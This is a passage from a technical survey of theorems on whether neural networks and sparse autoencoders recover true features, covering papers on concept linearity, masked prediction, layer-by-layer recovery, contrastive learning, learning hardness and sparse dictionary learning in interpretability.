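Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) seek a similar result for language models in *I Predict Therefore I Am*. They assume that discrete concepts c, such as topic or sentiment, generate both the text so far x and the next token y, and that x and y are independent given the concepts. The concepts can depend on one another in any way. They claim that the embedding f(x) is approximately a linear function of the values log p(c | x), one for each combination of concepts.

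A simple case shows where the logarithms come from. Suppose each combination c_j has a token y_j that occurs only with it. Then p(y_j | x) = p(y_j | c_j)p(c_j | x), so the log-ratio of y_j to y₀ equals log p(c_j | x) − log p(c₀ | x) plus a constant. By the earlier proof, f(x) is then exactly linear in these values. Real vocabularies are far too small to have a token for each combination, since 27 yes-or-no concepts have 134 million combinations. Even if the claim holds, a linear map from so many values to a few thousand dimensions cannot be inverted.

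The theorem by Liu and colleagues does not need special tokens. Besides diversity, it assumes that the text and next token together almost determine every concept, and that any two reference tokens in G imply nearly the same concept probabilities. It also assumes that replacing one reference token with another changes log p(c | x, y) by at most δ for every combination c. The approximation becomes accurate as δ approaches zero.

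The last condition looks too strong. By Bayes' rule, the change in log p(c | x, y) equals

log [p(y_j | c)/p(y₀ | c)] − log [p(y_j | x)/p(y₀ | x)].

The first term does not depend on the text, so for a fixed c the second term can vary by at most 2δ between texts. Taken literally, the formula would require the reference tokens to have almost the same relative probabilities after every text. The embedding would then be nearly constant, unless G were close to singular. In their explanation, Liu and colleagues mention only the combinations relevant to a given text. That restriction might avoid the problem, but their formula covers all combinations.

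Their experiments do not settle the question. For each of 27 two-valued concepts, they took pairs of inputs that differ in that concept and compared the difference between the embeddings with the weights of a linear classifier trained on the same pairs. In Llama, Pythia and DeepSeek models, each classifier's weights aligned much more closely with the difference for its own concept than with the differences for other concepts. But a classifier trained on those pairs would tend to align with their difference anyway, and unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular.

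### Masked prediction

Some models, such as BERT, learn to fill in hidden parts of the data from the visible parts. In *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction*, Cai and Shi (2026) ask when a nearly optimal loss means that such a model has learned the true distribution of the data. Their theory reveals a weakness similar to the one with KL divergence, although it is not about representations or concepts.

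Suppose half of the documents are computer code and half are prose, and a model has learned the exact distribution of each kind but gives code a probability of only one quarter. When no part of a document is visible, this error adds 0.14 nats to the log loss (nats are the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). If the visible part identifies the kind of document with 99.9% confidence, the extra loss falls to about 0.0007 nats. Cai and Shi prove that if doubt about the kind shrinks exponentially as the visible part grows, the extra loss also shrinks exponentially, while the error in the model's overall distribution stays the same.

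The choice of masks can greatly speed up learning. In one simulation, where the masks left 31 of 63 symbols visible, gradient descent would have needed about 1.1 billion steps to halve the error in the proportions. When 10% of the masks left only one symbol visible, it took 776 steps. If all the symbols are hidden at once with probability π, then for any data the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's is at most the model's loss above the minimum possible, divided by π. This guarantee assumes that the model scores all the hidden symbols jointly, so it does not apply to BERT, which scores each hidden token separately.

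Next-token prediction from the start of a document avoids the problem in principle, because the losses on each token add up to the loss on the whole document. But the mistaken proportions add only 0.14 nats to the loss per document, which is 0.00014 nats per token in a document of 1,000 tokens.

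## Is there a proof that a deep network learns the true features in training?

None of the results below covers a deep network whose layers are all trained together on unlabelled data. The theorems of the last two sections mostly describe models that fit their data perfectly. Training starts from random weights and ends with an imperfect fit, so showing which features it learns requires a separate proof.

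### Recovering a random network layer by layer

*Provable Bounds for Learning Some Deep Representations* (Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2013) assumes that a deep network generated the data. The network's top layer consists of hidden on-off units, a small random fraction of which are on. Each unit in the next layer down sums the weights of its connections to active units above and switches on if the total is positive. Each lower hidden layer works the same way, but the observed data at the bottom are weighted sums without a threshold. The connections are sparse and random, and in the simplest version every weight is 1 or −1.

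The algorithm works upwards from the data. Two units that share a parent, meaning a unit above with a positive connection to both, usually switch on together when that parent is on. Two units with no shared parent are on together only when two different parents happen to be on at once. If each unit has about ten connections to the layer above, and 0.05% of the units in that layer are on, then in a million data points, on average, a pair with a shared parent is on together at least 450 times and any other pair at most 25 times.

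The algorithm then groups the units into families, each made up of one parent's children. It takes a pair of units that often fire together and collects every unit that often fires with both. Two parents rarely share many children when connections are random, so this collection is nearly always one parent's family plus a few strays, which a further check removes. The algorithm can then infer the hidden values for each data point, because a parent must be on if enough of its family is on.

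The algorithm finds the negative connections by elimination. If a unit is on while only one of its positive parents is on, it has no negative connection to any other active unit, because such a connection would have cancelled the parent's input. After enough data points, the pairs not yet ruled out are the negative connections. The algorithm then uses the recovered hidden values as data for learning the next layer up. The bottom layer has no on-off step, so there the algorithm uses correlations among three units instead of two.

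With weights of ±1, this method recovers almost every network of this kind exactly, in polynomial time. The proof for several layers depends heavily on the connections being random. Units in a middle layer may share a grandparent, so they are not independent, but the randomness keeps these extra correlations small.

Trained networks differ considerably from the networks the theorem covers. The theorem allows each unit at most n^0.2 connections to the next layer, which is about five for layers of 4,096 units, and with ten hidden layers the limit falls to about two. A standard dense layer connects every unit to all 4,096. Training also sets the weights for a purpose, so they are unlikely to be random, and Arora and colleagues concede that convolutional layers are "decidedly nonrandom". The algorithm also needs higher-level features to connect to nearly separate sets of lower-level features,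 but related concepts such as "dog" and "wolf" would share many, including fur and ears.

Even if data did come from such a network, the theorem would not show that ordinary training finds it. Arora and colleagues say they could not analyse existing training algorithms.

### Gradient descent with labels

*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) analyses gradient descent starting from random weights. The data follow the dictionary-learning model, x = Az plus noise, where the columns of A are n perpendicular atoms in n dimensions. The coefficients z are independent and symmetric around zero, and about k of them are nonzero at a time, where k is at most slightly below √n. Each data point also has a label, the sign of a weighted sum of its coefficients, with similar weights for all atoms.

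The network has one hidden layer with slightly more than n neurons. This is enough for every atom to have at least one neuron that happens to point slightly more towards it than towards any other atom at the start. Gradient descent increases the neuron's component along that atom faster than its other components, so the difference grows.

Up to scale, each of these neurons converges to its own atom plus a multiple of about k/n of every other atom. For n = 4,096 and k = 20, with constants set to one, each unwanted term has length 0.005. Together, the 4,095 unwanted terms have length 0.31, so the neuron's cosine with its atom is 0.95.

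The unwanted part appears because the weighted sum of all the atoms is correlated with the label, so every gradient step adds a little of that sum to each neuron. This would happen even if the neurons started exactly at the atoms, so in this model gradient descent moves away from the true dictionary. Unlimited data and much longer training don't remove the unwanted part.

The unwanted part has little effect on ordinary inputs. For an input of length one, it typically contributes about 0.005 to a neuron's input, and the network classifies nearly every example correctly. But a perturbation of length 0.2 in its direction contributes about 0.06. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that perturbations of roughly this length, 1/√k, make the network misclassify almost every input.

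Adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs altered to cause errors, fixes this. It makes the network provably robust to perturbations of about the same length while changing its weights very little. This is nearly a recovery theorem, but Allen-Zhu and Li point out that they cannot state exactly which features the network ends up with, because their theorem also allows weak methods of altering the inputs. With a good method, robustness implies that the unwanted part no longer affects the output much.

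The theorem holds with or without noise, even when the noise is stronger than the signal. Strong noise makes linear classifiers fail, but neurons that each respond to one atom above a threshold can filter it out. One weakness is that the proof assumes these thresholds rise on a fixed schedule instead of being learned. Allen-Zhu and Li say that the proof extends to learned thresholds if there is enough noise along the individual atoms.

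They also trained a ResNet-34, a deep image classifier, on small photographs. Adversarial training raised its accuracy on perturbed images from 0% to over 42%, while most neurons kept roughly the same direction. This result fits the theory, but nobody knows the true atoms of photographs, so it does not show that the neurons moved closer to them.

*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) argues that the analysis could extend to deeper networks, since purifying the features in the first layer is enough for robustness. This is a suggestion for further work, not a theorem. The argument also depends on sparsity, because purifying the neurons has no benefit if every feature is always active.

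### Contrastive learning without labels

Wen and Li (2021), in *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, remove the labels. They again assume perpendicular atoms and independent coefficients, but the coefficients are 0 or ±1, very few are active, and the data have many more dimensions than there are atoms. The noise is Gaussian and can be far larger than the signal. With 4,096 atoms in 4,096² dimensions, and constants set to one, the signal has a squared length of about 2 and the noise about 12,000. The noise is spread over so many directions that it adds only about 0.03 along any one atom, compared with 1 for an active coefficient. An active atom is therefore easy to detect if its direction is already known.

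The network has one hidden layer of about n^1.01 neurons for n atoms. In contrastive learning, each pair consists of two versions of the same data point. If the two versions are identical, the network can match them best by their noise, which is large and different in every data point. Wen and Li prove that its representation then depends almost entirely on the noise.

The result changes if each coordinate of the data point goes at random into one version or the other. The noise in different coordinates is independent, so it no longer helps match the two versions, but an atom spread over many coordinates still appears in both. The theorem shows that each neuron then learns a small number of atoms, and that every atom has at least one neuron of its own, whose cosine similarity with that atom approaches 1 as n grows.

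This is the closest result in this section to recovering a dictionary by training an ordinary network on unlabelled data. It doesn't identify which neurons are pure, and its thresholds follow a partly hand-set schedule, as in *Feature Purification*.

It also needs an augmentation (the change that makes the two versions differ) that removes the noise but keeps the features. Masking would not remove noise that affects neighbouring coordinates together, and it would erase an atom confined to one coordinate from one of the versions. In experiments on photographs, cropping alone left many neurons responding to mixtures of colours, and these neurons disappeared only when the colours were distorted as well. That is an improvement if colour is a nuisance, but it discards a true feature if colour counts as one. Wen and Li think that images need a hierarchical model and deeper networks, which they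 leave open.

### Deep networks on hierarchical data

Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) write in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that most theorems about training still cover two or three layers. Their theorem has no fixed limit on depth. In their model, the label is a symbol at the top of a tree. A rule chosen at random from m options replaces it with s new symbols, and further rules replace each of those. After L levels, the s^L symbols at the bottom are the input. No group of s symbols can come from two different parents, so the input determines the label.

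The learner is a convolutional network with L layers, one for each level of the tree. It trains one layer at a time, starting from the input, to predict the label from the first group of s symbols at that level. Each layer applies a fixed random nonlinear function and then learns a linear map, so training each layer is a convex problem.

Suppose a hidden symbol P can produce the groups xy and yx, while Q can produce xx and yy. If the label is "cat" for 70% of inputs that begin with a group from P and 40% of those that begin with a group from Q, the layer learns to output about 0.7 for xy and yx and about 0.4 for xx and yy. The next layer can use these outputs in place of the hidden symbols, because they differ between P and Q. The network therefore represents each symbol by label probabilities rather than by a dedicated neuron. If P and Q gave the same label probabilities, the layer would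 merge them, so the theorem requires these probabilities to differ between hidden symbols.

The difference in probabilities shrinks with distance from the label, to about m^(−L/2) at the bottom. Detecting a difference that small takes on the order of m^L examples, which matches the theorem's sample size up to smaller factors. For m = 4, s = 2 and L = 5, a deep network needs about 1,000 examples, while the conjectured requirement for shallow networks is m^(s^L), or about 2 × 10¹⁹. Ren and colleagues prove only the result for deep networks, and they assume that the designer knows s and builds the network to match the tree.

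*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) covers hierarchies of labels whose depth is polynomial in the problem size. Simple functions of the input determine the lowest labels, such as "curved line", and simple functions of lower labels determine higher ones, such as "wheel" and then "car". A residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output, learns all the labels when trained one layer at a time. Training does not require information about which labels belong to which level.

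However, every training example must come with the correct value of every label, including the intermediate ones. The network therefore learns to compute concepts that people have already named rather than discovering hidden ones. Daniely argues that the internet supplies many such labels, but acknowledges that a training example usually comes with only one of its labels. The theorem also requires far more depth than is practical. Even with the most favourable constants and a million examples, it requires about 510 layers for each level of the hierarchy, because errors in lower labels must become very small before the next level can use those labels.

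### Identifiable but infeasible to find

The intermediate labels make a large difference. Daniely notes that a deep hierarchy could compute a cryptographic function, which would probably be impossible to learn from the final label alone. Unsupervised learning lacks even the final label, and it can be hard with just one hidden layer.

Chen, Li and Li (2022), in *Learning (Very) Simple Generative Models Is Hard*, consider data that a small unknown network produces from Gaussian noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and each output depends on only about log n/log log n of them, where n is the dimension. The goal is to produce a distribution close to the data's, which is a weaker goal than recovering the network.

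In their hard cases, the data are Gaussian in every direction except one. That direction is identifiable, as in linear ICA, but it can be hard to find. The kurtosis search misses a source whose fourth moment matches a Gaussian's, such as one that equals √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each and is otherwise 0. The sixth moment still distinguishes this source from a Gaussian:

| Average of | Gaussian | ±1 source | Source with values 0 and ±√3 |
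|---|---|---|---|
| z² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| z⁴ | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| z⁶ | 15 | 1 | 9 |

Chen and colleagues construct networks whose output matches more of these moments almost exactly as n grows, although the distribution as a whole remains far from Gaussian. One could still find the direction by testing a fine grid of directions, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with n.

Their theorem covers statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages. These include most popular learning methods, such as gradient descent on an average loss. Any such algorithm needs either a number of averages that grows faster than any polynomial in n, or averages so precise that estimating them would take more than polynomially many data points. For n = 4,096, with constants set to one, the number of averages is about 10¹⁴. The theorem does not rule out methods that use individual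 data points in other ways, although Chen and colleagues note that closely related problems are also hard under standard cryptographic assumptions.

A lower bound of this kind means that every efficient algorithm of the type it covers fails on at least one network in the family. It doesn't mean that typical networks are hard to learn, or that natural data resemble the hard cases. Without further assumptions, learning the deep networks studied by Arora and colleagues would be at least as hard as breaking some cryptographic schemes, but networks with sparse random connections can be learned in polynomial time. Chen and colleagues also cite efficient algorithms for ReLU networks without a hidden layer, and for low-degree polynomials with slightly randomised coefficients. They call for finding natural conditions that make learning feasible.

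Sparsity may be one such condition. In the hard cases, the non-Gaussian direction is difficult to detect because its low moments match those of a Gaussian. Very sparse features have large excess kurtosis, so a simple test can detect them. If the features of natural data are this sparse, the lower bound gives little reason to think they are hard to find. But large fourth moments do not make every problem easy, especially when features depend on one another or the mixing is nonlinear.

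## Do sparse autoencoders inherit the guarantees of dictionary learning?

To find the features of a language model, researchers usually train a second, much smaller network on its activations. This network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), computes a code z from an activation vector x, and then an approximation x̂ of x from the code:

z = σ(W(x − c) + b), x̂ = Dz + c.

The encoder matrix W has one row per neuron, b contains one bias per neuron, and the vector c centres the data. The function σ sets some entries to zero. The columns of the decoder D are the atoms. Training adjusts W, b, c and D to reduce the average of ‖x − x̂‖². Some versions set D = Wᵀ.

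Three choices of σ are common. ReLU sets negative entries to zero and is usually trained with a penalty on the sum of the code's entries to encourage sparsity. TopK keeps only the k largest entries. JumpReLU leaves entries above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

Classical sparse coding has the same decoder and nearly the same loss, but it searches for the best code for each data point separately. An SAE replaces that search with one matrix multiplication and a threshold, which is known as amortisation. If the atoms are perpendicular and the coefficients nonnegative, a ReLU encoder with tied weights and a bias of −λ still finds the best code, because it computes exactly the soft thresholding that solves the ℓ1 problem. When atoms overlap, the encoder's code can differ from the best one.

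### What a single step costs

Suppose an SAE with tied weights has two unit-length atoms, a₁ and a₂, with a cosine similarity of 0.3. The data point a₁ then gives the two neurons inputs of 1 and 0.3, although the second feature is absent. A bias of −0.3 on each neuron removes the false activation but also shrinks the correct one from 1 to 0.7. The table compares three encoders on three data points.

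| Data point | True code | ReLU, bias −0.3 | JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | TopK, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 0) | (0.7, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.3) |
| a₁ + a₂ | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.3, 1.3) | (1.3, 1.3) |
| 2a₁ | (2, 0) | (1.7, 0.3) | (2, 0.6) | (2, 0.6) |

Rescaling the output cannot correct the errors in the ReLU column, because the first reading is too small when a₁ appears alone but correct when a₁ and a₂ appear together. Sparse coding with a small penalty recovers all three codes almost exactly.

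Untying the weights solves this case. The encoder row (a₁ − 0.3a₂)/0.91 has an inner product of 1 with a₁ and 0 with a₂, so it needs no bias. But such rows exist for every atom only if the atoms are linearly independent, which they are not under superposition.

O'Neill and colleagues (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that an encoder of this type cannot always find the right code, even where sparse coding can. To see why, suppose that any two atoms can occur together, that their coefficients vary in size, and that the output of neuron i always equals the coefficient of atom i. While the neuron is active, σ passes its input on unchanged. Adding some of another atom j to the data point must not change the output, so w_i·a_j = 0 for every j ≠ i. Increasing the coefficient of atom i must increase the output by the same amount, so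 w_i·a_i = 1. WA is therefore the m-by-m identity matrix, which has rank m. But W has only n columns, so WA has rank at most n, which is a contradiction when there are more atoms than dimensions.

The argument does not depend on training, so more data would not close the gap. The size of the gap depends on how much the atoms overlap. With random atoms in 4,096 dimensions and 20 features active at strength 1, the interference at a neuron whose feature is inactive is typically about √(20/4,096), or 0.07. The largest interference among 66,000 such neurons would be about 0.3, so a bias large enough to keep them all at zero also removes nearly a third of every active feature's strength.

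O'Neill and colleagues also found that more elaborate encoders recovered codes better for little extra computation. A natural way to improve the encoder is to add a second step that encodes whatever the first left out. In the two-atom example, the first step leaves 0.3a₁, which produces a false reading of only 0.09. A second step with a bias of −0.09 cancels that false reading and raises the true reading to 0.91. Multistep encoders are discussed again below, in relation to stability across training runs.

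An algorithm can learn an accurate dictionary even when its codes are wrong. The alternating algorithm of Arora and colleagues computes codes with one matrix multiplication and a threshold, as an SAE does, and it provably gets close to the true atoms. This is probably the classical guarantee that SAEs come closest to inheriting. But it requires a good starting point, and the algorithm's update differs from the gradient used to train SAEs. Researchers have tried to prove results about SAEs directly in three recent papers.

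### When do the true atoms minimise the loss?

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study an SAE with tied weights, no biases and no sparsity penalty. The data are x = Az, where A is the true dictionary and each entry of z is independently positive with the same small probability and otherwise zero. They claim that if the overlapping atoms of A form opposite pairs or regular polygons, A minimises the reconstruction loss at any level of sparsity. An SAE with this dictionary can still compute the wrong values for z.

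The paper's first example has atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The code (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) produces the data point (0.5, 0.2), from which the SAE computes the code (0.5, 0.2, 0). The strongest feature falls from 1.0 to 0.2, below the originally weakest feature, which stays at 0.5, and the third feature disappears. In a second example, three atoms lie 120 degrees apart, and the SAE turns the code (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) into (0.3, 0, 0).

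These examples are weaker evidence about SAEs in particular than they seem. In the first, the opposite atoms cancel before the SAE receives the data, so no method could distinguish (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) from (0.5, 0.2, 0), and sparse coding would return the same answer. In the second, the three atoms sum to zero, so again no method could recover the original code. The sparsest nonnegative code is (0.4, 0.2, 0), and the encoder is responsible only for the difference between that code and (0.3, 0, 0).

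The claim about the minimum also seems to be wrong for triangles. When two features of the triangle are on with strength 1, the reconstruction is only half as long as it should be. If each feature is on half the time, scaling up the weights to make the output 20% larger lowers the average loss by a fifth. The proof shows that the reconstruction errors average to zero, which is not enough to establish a minimum. The claim holds for opposite pairs because the reconstruction is exact.

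Cui and colleagues prove a more positive result for extreme sparsity, when almost no data point contains more than one feature. If no two atoms have a positive cosine, the true dictionary then reconstructs the data perfectly and gives the correct codes, since ReLU removes every negative reading. This condition is severe because at most 2n directions in n dimensions can avoid positive cosines with one another, so a layer with 4,096 dimensions could store at most 8,192 features. Adding a bias or using TopK could allow some positive overlap. However, dictionary learning is already easy when each data point contains only one feature.

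They also claim that in this limit the true dictionary is the only minimiser if the SAE has as many neurons as there are features. Their detailed argument covers two perpendicular features, but the claim fails for three. Suppose the features are the coordinate axes and the three neurons have weights (1, −1, 1)/√2, (1, 1, −1)/√2 and (−1, 1, 1)/√2. The first feature activates the first two neurons at 0.71 each, and their combined output is exactly (1, 0, 0). The other two features are reconstructed perfectly in the same way, even though each neuron responds to two features. Adding a fourth dimension shared by two opposite features gives a counterexample with superposition.

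A sparsity penalty would rule out this solution, because its codes sum to 1.41 instead of 1. Without the penalty, an SAE with at least 2n neurons can reach zero loss even more simply, by using one neuron for the positive part of each coordinate and another for the negative part. This reproduces any data, whether or not they contain features. In the synthetic tests by Cui and colleagues, the SAE had 200 neurons for 20 dimensions, and 40 would have been enough. Yet each neuron responded to fewer features as the data became sparser, so something in the training other than the minimum of the loss must have favoured the better solutions.

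### Reweighting the error

Their proposed remedy multiplies the reconstruction error in each dimension of x by a weight, with smaller weights for dimensions that mix many features. Let e be the error in the code when the SAE uses the true dictionary, and let Γ be the diagonal matrix of weights. The weighted reconstruction loss minus the squared error in the code then equals the average of

eᵀ(AᵀΓ²A − I)e.

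A low reconstruction loss would guarantee accurate codes if the weights could make AᵀΓ²A equal to the identity, but no weights can, because AᵀΓ²A has rank at most n and the identity has rank m. In the first example above, the error in the code is (0, 0.8, 0.8). The dictionary maps this error to zero, so it doesn't affect the reconstruction loss under any choice of weights.

The remedy may still help in practice. In the synthetic tests, it reduced the error in the codes when the features were not very sparse. Cui and colleagues also trained SAEs on all 12 layers of Pythia-160M, setting the remedy's weights from the variance of the activations. For each neuron, one language model wrote a description based on the texts that activated it most, and another used the description to predict which other texts would activate it. The average accuracy across layers rose from 76.1% to 79.8%. This score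 measures how easy a neuron is to describe, so it can't show whether the SAEs recovered Pythia's true features, which are unknown. The proofs are also written for ReLU, while these SAEs used TopK with 32 active neurons.

### Features that rarely occur together

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* contains a uniqueness theorem and a recovery theorem. The uniqueness theorem does not assume that the codes or atoms are random. It has these conditions on the data:

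- Each data point contains at most s features, where s is a constant, and all coefficients are nonnegative.
- When a feature is present, its coefficient is on average not close to zero.
- The atoms are nearly perpendicular.
- Among the data points that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature is far below 1/√m, where m is the number of features.

The last condition makes the proof possible. Every data point that contains a given feature includes that feature's atom, but very few of these points include any other particular atom. Their average therefore points almost exactly along the feature's atom. The proof uses this to construct a linear map that approximately recovers the whole dictionary from the data.

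The conclusion is unusual because it holds even when the number of features is unknown. Any other dictionary that meets the same conditions must approximately match the true one, except that it may split a feature into several narrower ones that combine to give the original. Under the theorem, feature splitting is therefore a harmless ambiguity. Like the 2006 theorem of Aharon and colleagues, it compares the true dictionary only with others that meet the same conditions.

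For 65,536 features, the 1/√m limit on co-occurrence is 0.4%. This excludes hierarchies such as "elephant" and "animal". It also excludes common features, even independent ones, because a feature that is active in 5% of all data will be active in about 5% of the data points that contain any unrelated feature. In a simulation with 256 features in 48 dimensions, where the limit is 6%, the share of recovered features fell sharply as co-occurrence approached the limit, so the condition affects how well the algorithm works as well as whether the proof holds.

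### A training method with a proof

The recovery theorem also assumes that the atoms are random Gaussian vectors and that all features are about equally common. It covers a simplified form of training in which every neuron has the same fixed negative bias. At each step, the algorithm moves each neuron's weight vector towards a weighted average of the data points that activate the neuron, then rescales the vector to length one.

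This update is very close to *Iterative Atom Refinement*, which also averages the data points with the largest inner products and repeats. It follows from the SAE's reconstruction loss only in the limit where the network's output scale goes to zero. In that limit, the reconstruction has no influence on training, and each neuron learns independently of the others.

The proof has two stages. With enough random neurons, each feature's atom initially has a large inner product with at least one neuron, so data points containing the feature tend to activate that neuron. Averaging these data points strengthens the feature, while the contributions of other features mostly cancel. After a constant number of steps, the neuron's cosine similarity with the atom is close to 1, and with high probability this happens for every feature.

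Relying on lucky initial weights takes a huge number of neurons. If each data point contains three features with equal coefficients, the formula requires about m³ neurons for m features, or 2.8 × 10¹⁴ neurons for 65,536 features. With ten features per data point, the exponent rises to 6.5. In simulations with the output at full scale, three or fewer neurons per feature were enough. Once one neuron has learned a feature, the reconstruction removes that feature from the error, so the remaining neurons learn others. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* acknowledges that its theory leaves out this benefit.

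The required amount of data looks much more reasonable, although the theorem doesn't give it as a single number. A feature that ever shares a data point with another must appear in far more than √m data points to keep the shared fraction below the limit. For 65,536 features and three per data point, this means well over 5.6 million data points, which are easy to collect from a language model.

The bias controls how often a neuron is active. The theorem requires a neuron to be active more often than its feature occurs, but less often than roughly the square root of the feature's frequency. This upper limit is lower when the features share few dimensions. The later conference version of *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* calls this matching of frequencies "neuron resonance".

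### From the theorem to Qwen

Group Bias Adaptation, the version for language models, builds on frequency matching by dividing the neurons into ten groups with target activation frequencies from 10% down to 0.1%. Every 50 steps, it lowers the bias of neurons that have been active more often than their target and raises the bias of those that have hardly been active. An ordinary optimiser trains everything else on the reconstruction loss. In simulations where half the features were rarer than the rest, using multiple groups recovered many rare features that a single target frequency missed.

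The preprint describes tests on 1,536-dimensional activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B, using autoencoders with 66,000 neurons trained on 100 million tokens. At the same number of active neurons, the new method's reconstruction error was about as low as TopK's and clearly lower than with an ℓ1 penalty. TopK requires choosing k, whereas the new method's results changed little once there were at least ten groups and the highest target was large enough. Its features were also more consistent between runs than TopK's, though in most comparisons less consistent than those learned with the ℓ1 penalty.

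One neuron was active just before the model produced the word "class" in computer code, and its activations fell into two clearly separated clusters, as one would hope for a real feature, but this is a single example. The theorem gives little support to these results because the method used on Qwen has changing biases, several groups of neurons, a different activation function and neurons that affect one another. The method's highest target frequency is also meant for features that occur in at least 1% of the data, which are too common to meet the theorem's condition on co-occurrence.

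### Many solutions and many places to get stuck

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* covers SAEs, transcoders (which predict a network component's output from its input) and crosscoders (which reconstruct several layers at once). It assumes that features are independent and extremely sparse, and it replaces the true loss with an approximation that sums the errors on data points with exactly one active feature.

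If we fix which neurons each feature activates, σ only switches a fixed set of neurons on or off, so the output is linear in the encoder and, separately, in the decoder. The approximate loss is therefore biconvex, meaning that it is convex in either one while the other stays fixed. As in classical dictionary learning, it is not convex in both together.

The loss is zero exactly when the SAE reconstructs each feature correctly on its own. Many SAEs can do this without learning the true features, including the one above whose three neurons each respond to two features. With ReLU and no bias, the true atoms may do slightly worse than such solutions, because positive overlaps between atoms leave a small error. The paper calls the problem underdetermined, which is true for the loss it analyses. That loss has no sparsity penalty, so only the TopK version limits the number of active neurons, through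 σ.

Training can also stop before the loss reaches zero. Suppose there are two perpendicular features and two neurons. The first neuron has encoder weights (1, 1) and decoder weights (½, ½), and the second is dead, meaning it is never active. The SAE then reconstructs both features as (½, ½), for a total loss of 1. Changing only the encoder or only the decoder of the active neuron cannot reduce this loss. The paper proves that if some encoder can produce a given division of the features among the neurons, and at least one neuron gets several features, then such a partial minimum exists for that division.

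Training does not necessarily get stuck at a partial minimum. In this example, changing the encoder and decoder together can gradually turn the first neuron towards a single feature. The loss stays at 1 throughout because one neuron cannot reconstruct two perpendicular features, so the obstacle is the dead neuron. This fits an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, in which restarting dead neurons after 5,000 steps lowered the final loss, though the experiment did not test whether the features were better.

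The theorem on feature absorption has a similar limitation. If one neuron can respond to all breeds of dog, then a separate neuron can instead take over border collies, leaving the first to respond only to the remaining breeds. The theorem shows that an encoder can produce this pattern, but not that training is more likely to produce it than the original one. Related breeds of dog also do not fit the assumption of independent features.

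### A benchmark with known features

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* introduces a synthetic benchmark to test recovery directly, with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions. The SAEs have 16,000 neurons. A feature counts as recovered if some neuron's encoder weights match it closely enough. The second column shows results with feature anchoring, a penalty that pulls some of the neurons towards known feature directions.

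| Method | Features recovered | With anchoring | Average active neurons, without anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0% | 0% | 2,787 |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0% | 1,572 |
| TopK | 84.9% | 87.6% | 54 |
| TopK over a whole batch | 84.8% | 89.4% | 65 |
| Crosscoder | 56.4% | 57.7% | 83 |
| Transcoder | 23.6% | 25.1% | 51 |

The contrast between the first two rows and TopK is the most useful result here. The two methods that recovered nothing each had well over a thousand active neurons per data point, more than the data's 768 dimensions. With that many active neurons, an SAE can reconstruct the data without finding any features. Stronger penalties might have changed the outcome, so this result isn't a fair test of ReLU in general.

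The benchmark doesn't test the theory very closely. Each feature is active 1% of the time, so a data point contains ten features on average, and only about 0.04% of data points contain exactly one. The approximate loss in the theorems includes only those single-feature points. TopK still did well, which is encouraging, but the proofs don't explain why.

Anchoring gives modest gains on this benchmark, and some of them come from giving the SAE some of the features it is tested on. The test used image embeddings from the CLIP model and treated the average embedding of each ImageNet class as a true feature. Anchoring to 30 of these averages raised recovery from 0% to about 24%. That is more than the anchored classes alone would give, but class averages can resemble one another, so a neuron fixed to one may count as a match for several. Fixing some features also does not generally determine the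 rest.

### The theorems compared

Here n is the number of dimensions, m the number of features and s the largest number of features in a data point.

| Result | Data model | Sparsity | What the theorem covers | Data | What ran on a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | independent features, no positive cosines | almost never two features at once | minimum of the reconstruction loss | unlimited | TopK with a weighted loss |
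| *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, uniqueness | no random model; rare co-occurrence, nearly perpendicular atoms | constant s | the dictionary, up to splitting | well over m√m/s points if features co-occur | no algorithm |
| *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, recovery | as above, with Gaussian atoms and balanced features | constant s | training with a fixed bias and separate neurons | as above | adaptive biases in ten groups, interacting neurons |
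| *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* | independent features, small cosines | almost never two features at once | zero-loss solutions and partial minima | unlimited | SAE with restarts of dead neurons |

Only the theorem in the third row proves that a training procedure finds the features, and that procedure differs from the one its inventors ran on Qwen. None of these theorems shows that training a TopK SAE from random weights recovers a dictionary, although TopK did best on the benchmark with known features.

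## What do sparse autoencoders find when the data have no true sparse features?

The recovery theorems so far assume that sparse features generated the data. Nobody knows whether this is true of a language model's activations, and an SAE returns a dictionary either way. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, makes no assumption about how the data were generated and derives conditions that every optimal dictionary must meet. If an odd property of SAE features follows from these conditions, it may not be evidence of anything about the network.

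### Which features can coexist

Dorrell studies the average of ‖x − Az − b‖² + 2λ‖z‖₁, where the codes z are nonnegative, the atoms (columns of A) have length one, and the bias vector b is free. This objective has no encoder, so the conditions describe an SAE that always finds the best code. The method extends the local analysis of Gribonval and Schnass.

At an optimum, no small change can lower the loss. One such change tilts atom j slightly towards atom d:

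z_d a_d + z_j a_j = (z_d − cz_j)a_d + z_j(a_j + ca_d).

The reconstruction stays the same, but the penalty changes in two ways. The coefficient of atom d shrinks, which lowers the penalty in proportion to cz_j. The tilted atom has length greater than one, so rescaling it to unit length enlarges its coefficient and raises the penalty in proportion to cz_j cos θ_dj, where θ_dj is the angle between the atoms. Overall, the penalty falls unless the two atoms point the same way.

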